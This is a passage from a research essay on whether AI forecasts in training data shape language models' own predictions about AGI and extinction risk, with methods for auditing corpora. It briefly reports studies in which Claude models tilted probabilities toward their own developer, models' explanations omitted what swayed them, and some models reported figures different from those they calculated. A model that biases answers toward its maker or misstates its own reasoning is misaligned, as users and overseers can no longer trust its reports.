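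Researchers could avoid that problem at first by making up technologies that nobody has written about. They could make up 60, write ten forecasts for each, and assign 20 technologies to each row of the table. One model would then provide 20 tests of each version. Bordt and Pawelczyk showed that experiments can be combined in this way. They ran ten unrelated experiments in a single training run, with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and devised a way to check whether the experiments affect each other. If the articles averaged 600 tokens, all 51,000 would add about 31 million tokens, or 0.03% of a corpus of 100 billion.

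Experiments with invented technologies can show whether copying shifts forecasts in general, but not whether it can outweigh everything else a corpus contains about AI. To test that, researchers would have to remove as many existing AI forecasts as they could find and train a separate model for each of the three versions, because a single model can't have three training histories on the same question. They would need several runs of each version to distinguish the effect of copying from chance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) proposes the simpler test of withholding published risk estimates from training and seeing whether models' answers change.

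The researchers should record the probability each model gives to all ten answers, including "never", rather than only comparing pairs of dates, for the reason Krestnikov identified. They should also ask each model what the ten experts predicted. A model might describe the experts' range correctly and still give 2027 as its own forecast, which would mean it had learned the disagreement but not used it. To see whether the forecast affects advice, they could ask, without mentioning AI or any date, whether a 20-year-old should begin ten years of training for a profession.

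Finally, they should give all the models the same post-training, once with no examples about forecasts and once with a few hundred cautious ones, and repeat all the questions each time. If the three versions still gave different dates after the cautious examples, developers could not rely on a small amount of post-training to correct a skewed corpus. If the dates disappeared from the direct answers but the career advice still differed between versions, the cautious examples would have changed only what the models say when asked directly about forecasts.

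## What language models say about the future of AI

Developers have trained hundreds of models on web text containing many AI forecasts, and anyone can ask those models for their own forecasts. The answers reflect the combined effect of every step from the interview to post-training, but they don't show which step was responsible.

### 241 models and one survey question

The most extensive evidence comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, by Julian Kauk of Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany. On November 6, 2026, Kauk asked models from 33 developers a question from the 2023 ESPAI, worded exactly as AI researchers had seen it. The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no time limit. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause from a list of four,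 and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access. The 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total.

The table compares the models' answers at their default settings with those of the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

| | Models | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 241 | 1,321 |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
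| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

On this question, the models' answers are less extreme than the researchers'. At least 90% of the models were within 11 points of the researchers' median of 5%. The models' median is twice as high as the researchers', but their mean is six points lower, so whether the models are more pessimistic depends on which average is used. Kauk warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among people. Someone who asked three chatbots and got 8%, 10% and 12% could easily conclude that experts roughly agree.

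More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For an otherwise typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Newer models gave about the same estimates as older ones, but their estimates varied less from model to model. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points among later ones.

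More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, but it widened the intervals, mostly by raising the upper end. The upper end was 1.5 points lower without reasoning than with medium reasoning, and 2.7 points higher at the maximum setting than at medium.

Loss of control over AI was the chosen cause in 88% of answers, competitive pressure in 10%, organisational failures in 1% and deliberate misuse in almost none. Kauk shuffled the options for each query, so their order cannot explain this result. The wording of the question might explain it, since "disempowerment" is nearly a synonym for losing control.

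### Five possible explanations

At least five processes could produce these answers. They would have different effects on the centre and spread of the models' estimates.

| Explanation | Predicted centre | Predicted spread |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a much-repeated figure | That figure | Very narrow, with many identical answers |
| Averaging what people wrote | The average of the written record | Narrow, if models learn from similar text |
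| Over-representation of alarming text | Above the experts' typical answer | No narrowing |
| Moderation by post-training | Somewhere that raters find reasonable | Narrow, if developers use similar methods |
| The models' own reasoning | Wherever the arguments lead | Wide, unless the models make similar assumptions |

Copying is an obvious possible explanation, because people have repeated figures near 10% for years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at one in six, with about ten percentage points of that coming from AI. It also cites estimates of 10% to 25% from the heads of AI companies. The claim about "half of AI researchers" used the same 10%. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%", which CBS News and many other outlets reported in September 2026, came too late to explain the result, because about half of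 Kauk's models were already available in early March and release date made no clear difference to the estimates.

The survey's answer to this question was 5%, so if the models copied a figure, it was probably a different one, possibly the answer to another question. In an informal poll on the website of Opper, a company that lets users put questions to many models at once, Grok 4 answered 10% and gave the 2023 survey's median as 10%, with a 90% range of roughly 2% to 30%. One question in the survey had a median of 10%, but the range Grok 4 gave is far too narrow for the question Kauk used. However, people often choose 10% for anything unlikely but serious, and a model could have picked up that habit without learning any particular forecast.

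The models' explanations do not settle whether the models copied. Kauk found that 18% of the explanations contained a word such as "survey", "expert" or "researcher". This is a rough measure, because an explanation could mention AI safety researchers without citing a forecast, and a model could rely on a survey without mentioning it.

Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. Averaging would explain why the answers vary so little. It is harder to explain why they centre below the researchers' average answer of 16.2%. The models' training text may contain lower estimates than the survey does, or give more weight to people who gave low ones. But nobody knows the average estimate in that text, so this explanation could fit almost any result.

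The data count against the idea that a model picks at random from the estimates in its training text. Those estimates probably vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. If each answer were a random draw from the researchers' answers, the averages of five answers would have a standard deviation of about 10.3 points (23.0 divided by the square root of five), but the actual figure was 4.6. The models' answers also form a single tight cluster, whereas faithfully copying polarised estimates would produce a wide scatter or two clusters.

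A written record full of alarming text could raise the centre of the models' estimates, but it would not narrow their spread. The models' median fits this explanation, but their mean does not. Sceptics often give no number, so the numbers in the record may also be higher than opinion as a whole. The models' focus on loss of control could also come from the large amount of writing about rogue AI, although much of it gives no probabilities.

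Post-training could have removed the extremes. The people who rate a model's answers may dislike both "zero" and "70%", and if many developers use similar methods, their models will give similar answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites research in which reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training, made models' outputs less varied, and an experiment in which GPT-3.5 answered some social-science questions nearly the same way every time. But it cautions that neither result shows that post-training caused the low variation in the models it tested.

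Models' survey answers vary too little on many other subjects as well. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites studies in which models matched people's average answers but not their variety. In *Leveraging Interview-Informed LLMs to Model Survey Responses* (2025), models' questionnaire answers varied much less than people's, even when the prompts included details about the person they were imitating. A tight cluster is therefore only weak evidence about AI forecasts in particular. The models' average answers in the 2025 experiment were also closer to the ends of the scale than people's, so tightly clustered answers aren't necessarily moderate.

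On average, extra reasoning barely changed the models' estimates of the risk. It probably would have changed some of them if the models had worked out the risk for themselves. Extra reasoning doesn't reliably improve models' numerical estimates on other subjects either. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for population statistics and found that more reasoning effort didn't consistently make their answers more accurate. The best evidence for independent reasoning is that more expensive models gave higher estimates of the risk, perhaps because they understand it better. But they may also remember more of what people have written, or have had different post-training.

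In another informal poll on Opper's site, a user told language models to build a mathematical model of the risk from first principles, without using anyone else's estimate. The median of 49 answers was 21%, and they included 1% from GPT-5.5 pro and 64% from DeepSeek V3.2. Some models reported a different figure from the one they calculated. Grok 4 multiplied its assumptions to get 7.8% but reported 12%, and Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% but reported 7%. The poll suggests that the tight cluster depends partly on models being free to use familiar figures, but this is weak evidence because the question also covered catastrophes short of extinction.

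The explanations can also be true together, which is the main reason Kauk's data cannot distinguish between them. Suppose one model learns from a corpus whose estimates have a median of 25%, and post-training lowers its answer to 10%. Another might learn from a corpus with a median of 5%, and post-training might raise its answer to 10% because raters think 5% sounds complacent. The two models would give the same answer despite learning from very different estimates, so a moderate answer is not evidence that the training text was balanced.

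### A company's name in a tweet

Training text is not the only influence on a model's forecast. In *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues showed models a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus arguing that large language models (LLMs) will not lead to AGI. They then asked for the probability that LLMs will lead to AGI by 2035 or, in one wording, over the next decade. Some versions of the post ended by tagging Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. The tag should not have mattered, because the question said that any company's success would count.

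The researchers used three wordings and collected 1,000 answers from each model for every combination of wording and tag. The table shows how much the probability changed when the tag named the model's own developer instead of another company.

| Model | Average change | Range across the three wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +3.2 points | +1.4 to +6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +2.8 points | +1.3 to +4.5 |
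| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.2 points | −1.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.3 points | −1.0 to +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −3.9 points | −9.7 to +0.4 |

Betley and colleagues interpret the Claude results as a preference for Anthropic. Gemini moved in the opposite direction, which they don't explain. Each model's training was the same throughout, so differences in the number of copies of a forecast in the training data cannot account for these changes.

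Most of the shifts are small, but Kauk used only one English prompt, and the cheapest and most expensive models in his study differed by only about six points. Another wording could therefore erase or reverse a difference of a few points between two models. Larger changes to the question may matter more. In a poll on Opper's site that offered ranges of probabilities, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 all chose 26% to 50%, far above the cluster in Kauk's data.

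The models' written reasoning mostly did not mention possible bias towards or against the tagged company. A model's explanation can omit something that affected its answer, which is another reason not to rely much on the 18% of explanations that mention surveys or experts.

Stated probabilities are also poor evidence of a model's beliefs or its behavior in other tasks. As Kauk notes, a model's outputs are not beliefs, and training can change what a model says more than what it does. An answer of "10%" shows what a user who asks that question will probably read, but not that the model would use 10% when helping someone plan a career or write a policy.

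### When will AGI arrive?

Kauk's question is about the size of a risk, but many of the most-repeated forecasts are dates. The most basic test of the suspicion that models have learned dates that are too early would be to ask a broad range of them in what year AGI will arrive, using the wording of an expert survey. No study appears to have done this.

In the closest study, *AI Predicts AGI*, Davide, Torre and colleagues (2024) asked 16 models how likely AGI was by late 2030. The answers ranged from 3% to 47.6%, with a median of about 12%. The researchers describe the median as close to the 10% chance by 2027 in the 2023 ESPAI, but acknowledge that the two questions differed. The match is also less close than it looks, because the ESPAI respondents' probability for 2030 must be at least as high as their probability for 2027.

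The prompt probably influenced the answers a great deal. It included a "base rate" of 1% for AGI by late 2030, and most of the models started from that number and adjusted it. It also set unusual conditions, such as an AI running a multinational company for a year and making record profits. All 16 models are now more than two years old. Seven of the models referred to earlier forecasts, such as Ray Kurzweil's prediction of AGI by 2029, and this is the study's most useful finding on the question of copying.

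Kurzweil's date also came up in an informal poll by Opper, in which models discussed when AGI would arrive and then voted. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose 2029, partly because it matched Kurzweil's prediction, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose 2030. In a separate poll on Opper's site, Claude Opus 4.6 chose 2040. The models had read each other's arguments, so neither vote reliably measures what a model would predict on its own. But Claude's two answers differ by ten years, which is as large as many of the biases researchers would want to detect.

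In ESPAI, researchers who were asked for a year gave earlier dates than those who were asked for a probability. A study should therefore ask models both versions of the question and compare their answers to each version with the researchers' answers to the same version.

### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

A simple first test would be to ask models about many unlikely disasters that have no well-known published probability. If they usually answer about 10%, their figure for AI is probably a default answer rather than a copied forecast. Researchers could also count how many of the individual answers Kauk released are exactly 10%, which the five-run averages in his paper don't show.

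To measure the effect of post-training, researchers could compare a finished model with the base model it was made from. Some open projects, including Olmo 3, publish both. A base model continues a text and doesn't reliably answer questions, so researchers would have to give it the beginning of a survey response or an interview and record how likely it considers each possible next number. They would need many different beginnings, because a base model might predict a higher number for a speaker at a safety conference than for a sceptical professor. If the base model spread its probability over many numbers and the finished model's answers were all near 10%, post-training would be the likely cause of the tight cluster, but copying from the training data would be more likely if the base model already had a sharp peak at 10%.

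If a model's training data is public, researchers could find the estimates in it and check whether the model's answer is closest to the most common estimate, the median or the mean. These three numbers might be similar in one corpus, so the test would need several models trained on corpora with different estimates.

News events provide a natural experiment, but Hubinger's forecast is hard to use as one. Models already gave answers close to his "more than 10%", so even a strong effect on later models might not be visible. But his forecast covered only ten years, so researchers could ask models for the risk within ten years and compare versions whose training text ends before and after September 2026. A higher estimate from the later versions would suggest that the forecast influenced them, but other events that autumn also made people more worried about AI and could have contributed to the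 rise.

Kauk proposes the most direct test, which is to train a model without the published estimates. If its answers stayed near 10%, copying those estimates could not be the main cause. The researchers would also have to remove text written by earlier models, since a chatbot's "about 10%" could reintroduce the figure. They could learn more by training two further models, one on a corpus with the published estimates changed to 2% and the other on a corpus with them changed to 40%. If the answers moved to about 2% and 40%, the models would be repeating the estimates in their training data. If the base models gave different answers but both models still answered about 10% after identical post-training, post-training would be hiding the difference between the corpora.

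## Auditing a corpus for AI forecasts

Several of these tests require knowing which forecasts are in a training corpus and how many times each appears. Nobody appears to have counted them. The closest finished audit is a count of political text, and researchers could reuse much of its method.

### An audit of political text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three open models, which they chose because the models' training data barely overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from Dolma 3 and 200,000 each from most other datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models then labelled each English document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, which included non-political text.

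| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example conversations | Olmo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

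The labels contain errors, which the researchers measured on 2,923 news articles that people had already labelled. Recall, the share of articles of a given kind that the classifier caught, was 59% for left-leaning articles and 75% for right-leaning ones. Precision, the share of its labels that were correct, was 83% and 80%. A standard correction uses both numbers:

True number ≈ number labelled × precision / recall

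For Dolma 3, this raises the ratio from 1.77 to about 2.3, so the classifier probably understated the imbalance.

Error rates from a test set may not apply to a corpus. The classifier wrongly labelled 14% of the neutral news articles as left or right. At that rate, mistakes alone would have put about 13% of Dolma 3 in one of the two political categories, but the classifier put only 6% there in total. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics and are easier to label than news. A second test used documents from the Dolma corpus, but none of them were neutral, so the precision on ordinary pages is unknown. An audit of forecasts should measure errors on a random sample of the corpus.

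Ceron and colleagues also checked their result by counting documents from 94 popular US news outlets. In Dolma 3, 84.6% of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets were left-leaning, so equal numbers of documents from each outlet would have given 79%.

### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

The researchers then compared the datasets with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. They scored each dataset on each issue:

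Stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

The models' scores came from 2,160 answers to each of 239 policy statements, collected with varied wording. Across seven model-dataset pairs, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.88, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

Each correlation is imprecise because it comes from eight points, one per issue. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon2 and RefinedWeb, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile, with an interval that included zero.

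A more basic problem is that the datasets resemble each other. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. If A and B have a correlation of r₁, and B and C have one of r₂, the correlation between A and C has a minimum:

Minimum = r₁ × r₂ − √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)]

With correlations of 0.88 and 0.997, the minimum for the third is about 0.84. Falcon2's answers must therefore correlate strongly with the stances in the Pile, although its developers did not train it on the Pile. A high correlation is not evidence that a model learned its stances from one dataset rather than another.

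A base model's opinions can only come from its training text, but the number of documents on each side may not determine them. The side with more documents might also have better arguments or more formal sources, and either could produce the same correlation. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish cause.

A correlation also doesn't measure whether the model's scores are the same size as the dataset's. If every model score were half the dataset's score, the correlation would still be 1. Size is the main question for AI forecasts, where it separates an answer of 2030 from one of 2040. A single question about AGI would give only one data point, so researchers would need questions about many different events.

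An audit is more informative with an experiment. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, first found text written or selected by the Chinese state in an open training corpus. They then trained Llama 2 13B further on news articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect. For forecasts, the equivalent would be the experiment that varies only the number of copies.

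### Searching for exact phrases

Free tools can already count any phrase in several open corpora. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes one that uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. All the places where "AGI by 2030" begins are next to each other in this list, so the program finds the first and last and subtracts to get the count. Each step halves the part of the list left to search, so about 41 steps are enough for 1.4 trillion entries. The tool covers Dolma, the Pile and two other corpora, five trillion tokens in all, and usually counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds. It can also find documents that contain a combination of phrases, such as "AGI" with either "2027" or "2028".

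The original infini-gram index takes up several times as much space as the text. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compresses the index to 44% of the text's size, which made it possible to cover 46 terabytes, including DataComp-LM's filtered corpus and three unfiltered crawls from early 2025. Comparing forecasts in the filtered corpus with those in the crawls would not isolate the effect of filtering, because DataComp-LM's pages end in 2022 and any difference could come from two years of news about AI. The tool is also case-sensitive, and impractically slow at finding two phrases in the same document.

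Counts can vary greatly between web crawls. Xu and colleagues searched for passages from SQuAD, a reading test for language models, and found that 2.7% of the passages they checked were largely present in one 2025 crawl and 33.0% in the next. An audit of forecasts should therefore use several crawls.

OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of a phrase. As Liu, Blanton and colleagues explain in *OLMoTrace* (2025), it works in five steps:

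1. Find the longest passages in the answer that also occur word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the passages made up of the rarest combinations of words, up to 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each passage.
4. Merge overlapping passages and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for 4.6 trillion tokens. If an OLMo model answered "around 2040", a user could look for the sources of longer phrases nearby, but "2040" alone would probably be too short to pass the second step. The tool retrieves at most ten documents per passage, so its results don't show whether a passage has 12 copies or 12,000. Liu and colleagues also warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

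Exact matching misses paraphrases. "By 2030", "before the decade is out" and "within five years" can all express the same forecast, and the last can't be interpreted without the date of the statement. Copies that dropped a forecast's hedge are also hard to find. A search for "by 2030" returns them mixed with faithful quotations and even "not by 2030", and a search for the hedge itself, such as "though I could easily be wrong", returns only copies that kept it.

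*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tolerates substituted, added and missing words. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens, usually in less than 0.3 seconds. On its similarity scale, where 1 is an exact match, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62. Such a search would find more rewordings of a forecast, but it might also treat 2030 and 2060 as similar words. It penalises extra common words only lightly, so an added "not" might make little difference to the score. Because of these possible false matches, it is better for collecting candidate passages than for counting how often a forecast appears.

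### A record for each claim

No search can count forecasts reliably, so people or a carefully checked classifier have to review the candidates, and they should fill in the same fields for every copy. The table shows these fields filled in for the invented interview in which an expert gave "perhaps a 10% chance by 2030".

| Field | Full transcript | Article about the clip |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The expert | The expert |
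| Date of the statement | March 2025 | Not given |
| Event | AI can do most human jobs | AI can do most human jobs |
| Horizon | 2030 | 2030 |
| Probability | 10% | None |
| Hedge | "Perhaps", "I could easily be wrong" | None |
| How the page uses it | Reports it | Disputes it |

The last field matters because a page that mocks a forecast also repeats it. Researchers should also record the web address and crawl date so they can trace copies and choose the right survey for comparison.

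Two people should code part of the sample independently. When two annotators judged political stances for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement averaged 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.48 to 0.89 depending on the issue. Coders will probably agree more about dates than about hedges. A list of words such as "perhaps" isn't enough to identify hedges. *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (2021) concludes that cues other than hedging words also affect how certain a sentence sounds. In its tests, the predictions of a simple model that used all the words in a sentence had a correlation of 0.55 with people's certainty ratings, compared with 0.70 for a language model.

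### Finding rare forecasts

The number of forecasts that researchers need depends on how precise the answer should be. To estimate a share p to within a margin e at 95% confidence, the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The most demanding case is a share of 50%. A margin of five percentage points then requires 385 independent forecasts.

Finding 385 forecasts is the hard part. Nobody has measured how common AI forecasts are, but suppose one document in 100,000 contains one. A random sample of 500,000 documents would then contain about five forecasts, and researchers would need 38.5 million documents to expect 385. Ceron and colleagues' classifiers took about a day to label 100,000 documents on one graphics processor. At that speed, labeling 38.5 million would take one processor 385 days. If only one document in a million contained a forecast, finding 385 would take more than ten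 years.

A targeted search takes much less work. *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research* (2026) describes a method for finding statements about future research in scientific papers. The method combines cue words such as "will" and "could", a small classifier and a large language model. For AI forecasts, the cues could be a term for AI near a year, a length of time or a probability. Suppose the cues select ten million of a corpus's ten billion documents, including 80,000 of the 100,000 that contain a forecast. One in 125 of the selected documents then contains a forecast, so a random sample of 60,000 of them would include about 480 with forecasts.

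Even a good classifier will make many mistakes at this stage. If it catches 90% of forecasts and wrongly accepts 1% of other documents, it will accept 432 forecasts and about 595 other documents, so only 42% of the documents it accepts will be forecasts. On a test set in which half the documents were forecasts, that figure would be 99%. People should therefore read all of the roughly 1,000 documents it accepts, which is a manageable number.

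The search terms can also create a skew where none exists. Tice and colleagues removed text about AI using word lists that, among other rules, flagged any document pairing a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills" or "dangerous". They designed the lists to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of conflict between people and intelligent machines, and accepted many false positives. This suited their experiment, but in an audit of forecasts, a rule like this would be more likely to catch "AI could kill us by 2030" than "robots won't do most jobs before 2070". If a search caught 90% of early forecasts and 45% of late ones, a corpus with equal numbers of both would appear to have twice as many early ones.

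Forecasts without obvious cues are another source of bias. *Detecting Future-related Contexts of Entity Mentions* (2025) points out that some statements about the future contain only implicit markers. For example, a book about 2050 that never mentions AI implies a late forecast, but a search for AI terms would miss it.

Researchers can estimate how many forecasts a search misses by running a different kind of search on the same documents. For example, if a word search finds 800 forecasts, a search by meaning finds 500, and 400 are in both sets, then the word search found 80% of the forecasts that the other search found. If it also found about 80% of all forecasts, the total is about 1,000. Researchers should make this estimate separately for forecasts of early dates, late dates and "never", and use the results to correct the counts. The estimated total will be too low if both searches tend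 to miss the same forecasts. Checking a random sample of the unselected documents would hardly help, because in the earlier example only one in 500,000 of them contains a forecast.

Researchers should search beyond news sites. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of an open corpus, to state-coordinated news. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites.

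### Grouping copies into families

The next task is to decide which records are copies of the same forecast. *QUOTUS* (2015) matched each quotation from President Obama's speeches to its place in a transcript and grouped quotations whose places overlapped by at least five words. A paraphrase may not share five words with the original, so an audit of forecasts would also have to compare the speaker, event and horizon. A person would still have to check some cases, such as Chen's misattributed headline, which would look like a new forecast by Coxon.

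Existing quotation collections are useful for finding candidate forecasts but are a poor starting point for measuring skew. *Quote Erat Demonstrandum* (Vuković, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a search page for Quotebank, a very large collection of news quotations with their speakers. Quotebank can include only what journalists chose to quote. The collection used in *Multi-Level Modeling of Quotation Families Morphogenesis* (2012) is even more selective, because it leaves out quotations with fewer than five mentions. Researchers should instead choose experts at random, for example from the conference authors whom ESPAI surveys, and collect all their public forecasts, including those that were never copied.

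Once copies are grouped into families, counting the copies of each forecast is simple. The share of copies that keep the hedge depends on how it is averaged. Suppose one hedged forecast has 100 copies, ten of which keep the hedge, and 20 other hedged forecasts have five copies each, four of which keep it. Counting every copy equally, 45% keep the hedge, but the average across the 21 forecasts is 77%. An audit should report both, because the 45% measures what a model would read and the 77% measures what usually happens to an expert's hedge.

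### Why forty copies are not forty observations

If 40 articles repeat one clip, they all give the same date because of a single editor's cut. News outlets also copy quotations from each other. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media* estimates that when another Russian outlet used a quotation after a state-controlled one had, the earlier use caused the later one in 24.2% of cases on average.

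Whether this matters depends on the question. To estimate what share of the copies in one corpus give early dates, 385 randomly chosen copies are enough, even if many repeat the same quotation. To learn whether people generally repeat early forecasts more, or drop their hedges more, researchers need many different forecasts. A common approximation for how much information the copies provide is:

Effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

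Here n is the number of copies, m is the number in each family, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the copies in a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 385 copies come in families of 20 and the date is the same throughout each family, the effective sample size is about 19, and the margin of error grows from five points to 22. Hedges vary more within a family. If their ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 80 and the margin is 11 points.

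Families in a real corpus will differ greatly in size, which makes the formula less accurate. A better method is to draw whole families at random, with replacement, recalculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Ceron and colleagues resampled news outlets in the same way, because documents from one outlet are not independent.

### Where the skew enters

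To measure the skew, researchers could call a forecast "early" if it gives an earlier date than 90% of the answers to a matching survey question from the same period. If people repeated every expert equally often, about 10% of copies would be early. In a random sample of 385 copies, a share above 13% would be hard to explain by chance. If the true share were 15%, the audit would have about an 86% chance of detecting the difference. The same test should cover the latest 10% of answers, including "never".

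Repeating the count at every stage would show where the skew enters. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Stage | Early | Other | Early share | Change in the ratio of early to other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the survey | 10 | 90 | 10% | |
| Public forecasts, each counted once | 30 | 170 | 15% | × 1.6 |
| Copies in the crawl | 4,000 | 6,000 | 40% | × 3.8 |
| After deduplication | 1,000 | 3,000 | 25% | × 0.5 |
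| After the quality filter | 400 | 900 | 31% | × 1.3 |
| After repeating high-scoring pages | 800 | 1,200 | 40% | × 1.5 |

In this example, most of the skew comes from people who repeat early forecasts. Deduplication halves the ratio, and the two later steps restore it. Someone who compared only the crawl with the finished corpus would see 40% in both and conclude that the developers' choices had no effect.

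The comparison works only if every stage starts from the same pages. DataComp-LM's tools are public, so researchers could run them on a recent crawl and record which copies remain after each step. They would also have to repeat the work for other languages, where the sources of AI forecasts may differ greatly from those in English. For example, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

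### Results that would count against the suspicion

Researchers should publish their thresholds before they count, because there are many ways to find some kind of skew in a corpus. With the 13% threshold, if the early and late groups each made up less than 13% of the copies in the crawl, the audit would count against the claim that extreme forecasts are over-represented on the web. If the early share were 40% in the crawl but 11% in the finished corpus, the web would be skewed toward the early group, but building the corpus would have removed that skew.

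A large excess of both 2027 and "never" would count against a tilt toward early dates but support the idea of a missing middle. If copies of early and late forecasts kept their hedges equally often, that would weaken the theory that clipping makes early forecasts sound more certain. If the excess disappeared when researchers left out the most-copied family, the audit would have found one viral forecast rather than a general pattern. An excess that disappeared after researchers corrected for what the search missed wouldn't be evidence of a general pattern either.

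Even if a corpus is skewed, a model's forecasts may not be skewed in the same way. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) compared the Pythia models' predictions with how often each word came next in the Pile. The two matched almost perfectly for about 20% of the test phrases, but were far apart for many others. The match was especially poor for common phrases that many different words can follow. "AGI will arrive in" is probably such a phrase, so a model may not reproduce the mix of dates that an audit finds.

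### What outsiders can learn about closed corpora

Nobody outside the leading companies can search their training data, but prompting a model sometimes shows that it has memorised a passage. Waight and colleagues chose 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media and gave commercial models the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

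Researchers could do the same with passages from widely copied and rarely copied AI forecasts. For comparison, they should include similar passages published after the model's training data ends, which the model could complete only by guessing. Many famous forecasts are too short for this test. Hubinger's sentence about a risk of more than 10%, for example, has only ten words, so nothing would be left to complete.

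If a model correctly completes a long, unusual passage, that is good evidence that it trained on the passage. Failure is only weak evidence that it didn't, because the passage may have appeared just once in the training data, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite text. Outsiders also can't work out from the completion rate how many copies the training data contains, because memorisation depends on more than the number of copies.

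Comparing languages gives weaker evidence. In a blind test by Waight and colleagues, nine annotators judged a model's Chinese answers about China's leaders and institutions more favourable than its English ones in 75.3% of comparisons. If news in two languages repeated different AI forecasts, researchers could ask a model for its forecast in both languages. A difference could come from the training text, but also from the translation of the question or the post-training in each language.

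Outsiders can fill in the first three rows of the table of stages for a company's corpus, using surveys, public statements and Common Crawl. The last three rows depend on the company's filters and on how often it repeats each page. A company could run the audit internally and publish only the counts for those rows, without releasing any of its training text.
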